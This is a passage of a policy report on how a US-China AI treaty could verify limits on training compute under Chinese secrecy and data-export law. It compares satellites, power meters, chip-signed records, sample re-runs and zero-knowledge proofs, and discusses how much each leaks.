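The most damaging exception, in the U.S. Code, lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The Congressional Research Service points out that the convention has no provision for refusing one. Critics warned that other countries would adopt similar exemptions, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* predicted that they would use them to turn down American requests. India passed its own power of refusal two years after the American law, though the timing doesn't prove that India copied it. India's power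 covers a narrower class of sites but also allows refusal on economic grounds.

The American rule on bulk data is easier to reconcile with a treaty. The Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) restricts transfers to six "countries of concern", including China, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *How existing security frameworks can help meeting bulk data rule security requirements*. But it exempts official government business and transfers that an international agreement requires or authorises. Article 31 of the Data Security Law has no such exemption, so Chinese drafters could copy the American one. The American rule covers sensitive personal data and government-related data, so it would rarely affect a training log.

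The US government has itself become more secretive about AI. Because the benchmarks in the June 2026 executive order are classified, developers are in much the same position as a Chinese company that can't read a secrecy catalogue. The title of a Fortune article, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), indicates that smaller developers resented the secrecy. Officials also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian tester of AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the order. According to the Asia Society, a separate order under export control rules barred foreign nationals from using one Anthropic model, Fable 5. A similar order could stop Chinese inspectors from testing a model that the United States had agreed to open to them.

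Outsiders can often assess American exceptions more easily than Chinese ones because the US nuclear and chemical laws, unlike the AI benchmarks, state publicly who may refuse and on what grounds.

### What happens when both sides exclude sites

Both governments can sign sooner if each can keep its most sensitive sites out of the agreement. Chinese officials wouldn't have to decide how the secrecy law applies to a military cluster, and American agencies wouldn't have to open their own. Each side would also have less reason to complain about the other's exclusions.

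Exclusions do little to undermine the nuclear protocol, because the United States is legally allowed to have nuclear weapons and accepted inspections voluntarily. Under the reference agreement, an excluded site could hold the activity that the agreement is meant to reveal. Suppose each country had a million chips like those in the earlier example and excluded sites holding a tenth of them. At the same 40 per cent utilisation, each country's 100,000 excluded chips could complete two runs of 10²⁶ operations every 58 days, or about twelve a year. The secretariat could miss all of these runs even if it verified every declaration.

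Reciprocity can also lead one side to respond to a refusal with its own. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, and that the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before. An AI agreement could lose its inspections in the same way if each side responded to the other's exclusions by adding its own.

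Negotiators could limit the damage by capping the total number of chips at excluded sites without requiring either side to name the sites. To rule out even one training run like the 58-day example in that time, the cap would have to be below 50,000 chips, and both militaries might reject a limit that low. With a higher cap, each government would still know how much undeclared training the other could do if it kept to the cap. Someone would have to verify compliance, though, and the number of chips in China's military clusters is among the figures Chinese officials would be most likely to classify.

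## Technical methods that show compliance without exporting data

A treaty secretariat mainly needs to know whether a country kept a rule, and it can sometimes find out without seeing the underlying records. Inspectors did this under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, a missile that looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts built a detector that told the two apart by measuring neutrons, with little disruption to the site.

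Minimal disclosure reduces the number of protected records that leave a Chinese data centre, so its operator should need fewer approvals. But much of the technology isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to use, and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Ansari's rating |
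|---|---|---|---|
| Remote observation and power readings | Heat, buildings, electricity use | A rough estimate of computing | Usable now, for coarse detection |
| Chips that sign a record of their use | Counts of operations on each chip | A signed total, or pass or fail | Needs research and development |
| Re-running samples | Saved stages of a training run and its data | Match or mismatch | Needs research and development |
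| Cryptographic proofs | The same records, kept hidden | Yes or no, with a proof | Needs research and development |

### Satellites and power meters

Satellites can be used without Chinese approval, but they miss a lot. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders could find most data centres with at least 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 if nobody hides the sites. If a government hides them, outsiders can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 such chips. The cluster in the earlier example, with 50,000 chips about as fast as an H100, falls within that range.

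A power meter at a known data centre gives a better estimate. The meter is separate from the chips, so its readings don't depend on the operator's software. But it can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would cause false alarms.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements of Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing a perfect power meter could miss if the operator was trying to hide it. In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, which is no useful limit. Under a more realistic schedule, the operator could still hide at least 41 per cent. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the most they could miss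 fell to 5.9 per cent.

If those shares held for the example cluster, which could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 58 days at full speed, a meter alone could miss about 10²⁶ operations, as much as the whole declared run. Even the 5.9 per cent share would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, similar in scale to the training of the most powerful models of 2024. Power readings therefore seem useful mainly as a check on other evidence.

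Sensors could also expose trade secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. An agreement would therefore have to specify what each sensor measures and how often, so that none records more detail than verification requires.

### Chips that keep a signed record

A chip could count its own operations and sign the total with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone with the matching public key could check that the total came from that chip and that nobody had altered it. The secretariat could receive the total, or only a statement that it was below a limit.

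Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to resist a government that owns the chip. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. A stronger design seals a separate "guarantee processor" in a case with the AI chip. The processor monitors everything going in and out, and erases its keys if someone opens the case. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to deploy it widely. If they started now, on-chip metering would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

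Some chips can also run code in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or change. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, describes how a treaty between the United States and China could use this. One country could run agreed code on its private data and show the other only the result, along with evidence that the code and data were the right ones.

So far these methods have worked on a small scale. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model that ran on one chip. The evaluators put the extra computing at under 5 per cent, and most of the cost went on legal agreements and code review. But Google's own services signed and verified the evidence that the right code had run, so an outsider still had to trust Google. An American analyst would find it just as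 hard to accept a Chinese company's certification of a Chinese developer's result.

*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that such evidence shows which code ran, but not whether the code applied the right disclosure rules. If the agreed program had a flaw that printed chip counts in its output, the chip would still certify that the agreed program had run. Chinese secrecy officials would therefore need to review the program itself before approving it.

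### Re-running samples inside China

Re-running a sample of the work on a trusted computer fits Chinese law better than most other methods, because the records can stay in China. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a detailed version. It relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing a file changes its hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash.

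Applied to the reference agreement, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Small devices on the data centre's network cables copy the traffic and calculate hashes of it.
2. The secretariat receives only the signed hashes. The operator keeps the original records.
3. Later, the secretariat picks some hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching records into an isolated computer at the site.
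4. That computer checks the records against the hashes, repeats the work and reports the result in a form both sides have agreed.

Confidential data never leaves the facility, even in encrypted form. The operator can't change the data later without detection, because the secretariat already has the hashes.

Checking a random sample can be enough because finding a single false segment reveals cheating. If the 58-day run were divided into 83,520 one-minute segments and the developer had falsified 1 per cent of them, the secretariat could re-run 300 segments at random and have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing every false one. The test would repeat less than 0.4 per cent of the run and take about ten days on a trusted computer with 1,000 chips of the same kind and efficiency. This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment, which is difficult to achieve.

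Computers can produce slightly different results when they repeat the same AI calculation, and a cheat could blame a mismatch on that. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that modern software can repeat inference (running a finished model) exactly, provided the operator reports the relevant settings. The check then becomes pass or fail. To check training, developers would save the model at regular intervals and inspectors would repeat the steps between two saved versions, but no one has yet shown that a training run on 50,000 chips can be repeated as exactly.

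Someone also has to control the trusted computer. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, describes two options. The operator can re-run the work inside an enclosure the inspectors control, or the inspectors can re-run it inside one the operator controls. Chinese officials would surely prefer the second. Putting training records in a foreign-controlled enclosure in Beijing might not count as an export, but if the records were classified, it could count as giving state secrets to foreigners. The Americans would worry that a computer under Chinese control might report a match even when there was none.

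Harack and colleagues propose a shared data centre that both sides have verified. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) called trusted infrastructure of this kind "a tall order". Harack and colleagues would also have each data centre account for how its chips' time was used, so that inspectors could confirm there weren't enough unexplained hours for a forbidden run. That requires a complete list of chips, which is among the information China would be most reluctant to give.

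### Proofs that answer only yes or no

A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that shows a claim is true without revealing anything else about the information behind it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that uses medical records to judge whether an employee is fit for work. The employer could check, without reading the records, that the system had reached its conclusion properly.

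To apply this to AI training, the developer would first send the secretariat hashes of the data and the model, which commit the developer to that data and model without revealing them. It would then prove that each training step used that data and changed the model correctly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that existing methods can combine the proofs for individual steps into a single certificate for a whole run. Other proofs certify one property of the training, such as whether the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose.

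For the 58-day run, an ordinary declaration would list 50,000 chips, the dates and 10²⁶ operations, and so reveal the 40 per cent utilisation calculated earlier. If the agreement instead set a ceiling of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations for runs of this class, the developer would keep its chip records in China and prove that they added up to less than the ceiling. The secretariat would receive only the developer's name, the run's general purpose and confirmation that the run was below the ceiling, so it could not calculate how efficiently the developer had used its chips.

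If outside information from satellites and power records suggested that 50,000 chips had run for 58 days, an analyst could also infer that the developer had achieved less than 60 per cent of full speed, but that would rule out very little.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation that full cryptographic proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can add hundreds of seconds to a single query for a model with billions of parameters. Training a large model takes vastly more computation than one query. The paper proposes a faster method that checks a few randomly chosen parts of the calculation, but it reveals those parts to the person checking.

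No proof can cover a run the developer never declared. A developer could prove that its declared run stayed below the ceiling while training a larger model on a second cluster. The secretariat would have to combine the proofs with chip inventories, re-runs or inspections, which would require some of the disclosure that the proofs were meant to avoid.

### How small answers add up

Daley's proposal that the inspected country be able to check what monitors collect and keep is part of a wider requirement he calls "filterability". Filterability also means that the evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else the monitors could learn. He thinks it isn't enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they shouldn't have seen. He wants designers to specify what each method can reveal and to test this with repeated questions and with data from other sources. He also wants limits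 on how long monitors keep information.

Cankaya's design meets part of this requirement, because the operator automatically receives a copy of everything the monitoring devices send out. Chinese officials could compare that copy with the agreed list. They would find it much harder to confirm that the secretariat had deleted an old result, since a foreign government could have copied it first.

Daley also warns that a series of harmless answers can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of which chips are available can show how reliable a country's computing is. For example, suppose the secretariat knew that the 58-day run used between zero and 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and could choose the ceiling each time it asked about the run. By asking whether the total was below the midpoint of the remaining range, it could halve the range with every answer. Ten answers would narrow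 it to about 2 × 10²³ operations, or 0.2 per cent of the true figure. The agreement should therefore set a fixed ceiling.

A fixed ceiling can still reveal too much if it is too exact. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) notes that if a public claim fits only one possible system, anyone can reconstruct that system, however good the cryptography. For instance, a developer that proved its run stayed below 1.001 × 10²⁶ operations would probably reveal the total.

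Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced this leakage in six limited verification tasks, which is far short of a whole monitoring system. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for checking that lending models treat borrowers fairly, gives an upper limit on leakage. A pass-or-fail answer reveals at most one bit of information, so T rounds of k checks reveal at most T × k bits. If an AI agreement required five checks a month, each developer would reveal up to 60 bits a year, and just ten were enough in the example above.

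The number of bits disclosed also doesn't measure the harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that people who coordinate can use even a very narrow channel to pass on the most damaging fact. For example, one bit is enough to reveal whether a particular cluster serves the army. A Chinese official would reasonably care more about which questions the secretariat may ask than about how many it may ask.

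*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* finds that the timing and power use of computing jobs can reveal a research strategy even if all the data is sealed. If a laboratory had to send a proof as soon as each run finished, its rivals could follow its schedule. Sending proofs in monthly batches would hide most of the schedule, but it would be too slow to catch a dangerous run while it was in progress.

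### How Chinese law would treat a "yes"

Even a one-word result, such as "yes" for being below the threshold, is data under the Data Security Law, which covers any record of information. On its own, it would probably count as ordinary data and need no security assessment. But the blocking provision covers data of every grade, so sending the result would still need approval if officials considered the secretariat a foreign law enforcement body.

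Classified records cause more difficulty. Under the State Secrets Law's Implementing Regulations, a document that summarises an existing secret must have the same secrecy level. An official could argue that a "yes" calculated from a military cluster's logs summarises them, however little it reveals. The opposite argument seems better, since nobody can reconstruct the logs from the answer, but a classification officer who could be punished for a leak might not want to be the first to accept it. China's secrecy administration could rule in advance that certain results are unclassified even if the records behind them are secret.

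The secrecy law's rule on combined data might also cover a series of results. Officials would probably want to approve the full list of questions, how often the secretariat could ask them and how long it could keep the answers. These limits are easier to set for a yes-or-no system than for training logs, because officials know every possible answer beforehand.

Officials would have to approve the release of the answers before anyone knew them. An official who reviewed each result first would release a "yes" promptly but might never release a "no". Cankaya's hashes also need advance approval, because an operator that could hold them back could also replace the records they were computed from.

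A "no" would also bring back most of the disclosure problem, because it could result from cheating, a faulty chip or a software error. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on steps for revealing more information until they can tell an error from a violation. At each step the secretariat would probably ask for more detailed records, and the secrecy and data export rules would apply to them in full. Minimal disclosure might therefore spare China from exporting data in routine cases but help much less in a dispute.

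The equipment would also need approval. The Ministry of State Security would probably object more to a device that copies all of a data centre's traffic than to a power meter. If the data centre was critical infrastructure, its regulator would probably want to examine anything attached to the network. Signing and hashing use cryptography, which China regulates under a separate Cryptography Law, so the agreement should specify who clears the cryptographic parts of each device. Otherwise, an operator could learn after installation that one ministry had approved the device but another objected to its code.

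### Who would build the equipment

Neither country is likely to trust monitoring equipment that the other built. An American device in a Chinese data centre could secretly send out training data, and a Chinese device could report false totals. Inspection can't fully rule this out, because modern chips are too complex for anyone to confirm that they have no hidden functions. Cankaya assumes that each side will distrust every chip it didn't make, even after examining it.

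His design avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust. Each country would supply its own simple device to calculate hashes of the same traffic, and the two sides would compare the results, so a false hash from one device would show up as a difference. More powerful computers would re-run the samples in isolation, and their results could leave only through simple parts that both sides could inspect. Guards and cameras would protect the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar design for a gateway that records a cluster's traffic for later checks.

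Cankaya hopes to build such a system from existing parts within months, ideally for less than 1 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. These are goals, not test results, and he published the draft partly so specialists could find mistakes. In an online discussion of the draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that the two sides would still need a trusted way to track chips, because a government could build data centres unknown to the inspectors. Cankaya agreed and said the solution was more political than technical.

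Using several methods together should help, since a cheat would have to defeat all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. But adding layers would also reduce secrecy, because there would be more devices to approve and more results that someone could combine.

Joint design and testing could reduce distrust before either country depends on the equipment. Ansari notes that a guarantee processor could use open-source security designs, which experts from both countries could examine. Examining the design would help but wouldn't prove that a factory had followed it, so each side would still want to pick finished devices at random and take them apart.

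Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system. That is too slow for AI, so he suggests short rounds of tests that could begin unofficially or separately in each country. The testers would agree beforehand on what kinds of cheating to consider, disclose their funding and have others repeat their results. They would measure what each system leaks as well as what it detects. Governments could publish the conclusions and margins of error without revealing methods that would help someone cheat.

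An old, unclassified training run would be a sensible first test case. Chinese and American engineers could each try to extract secrets from the other side's test results, while Chinese secrecy officials watched and judged what an approved "yes" answer would reveal. The Chinese engineers might need permission to take part, and to travel if the tests were held abroad.
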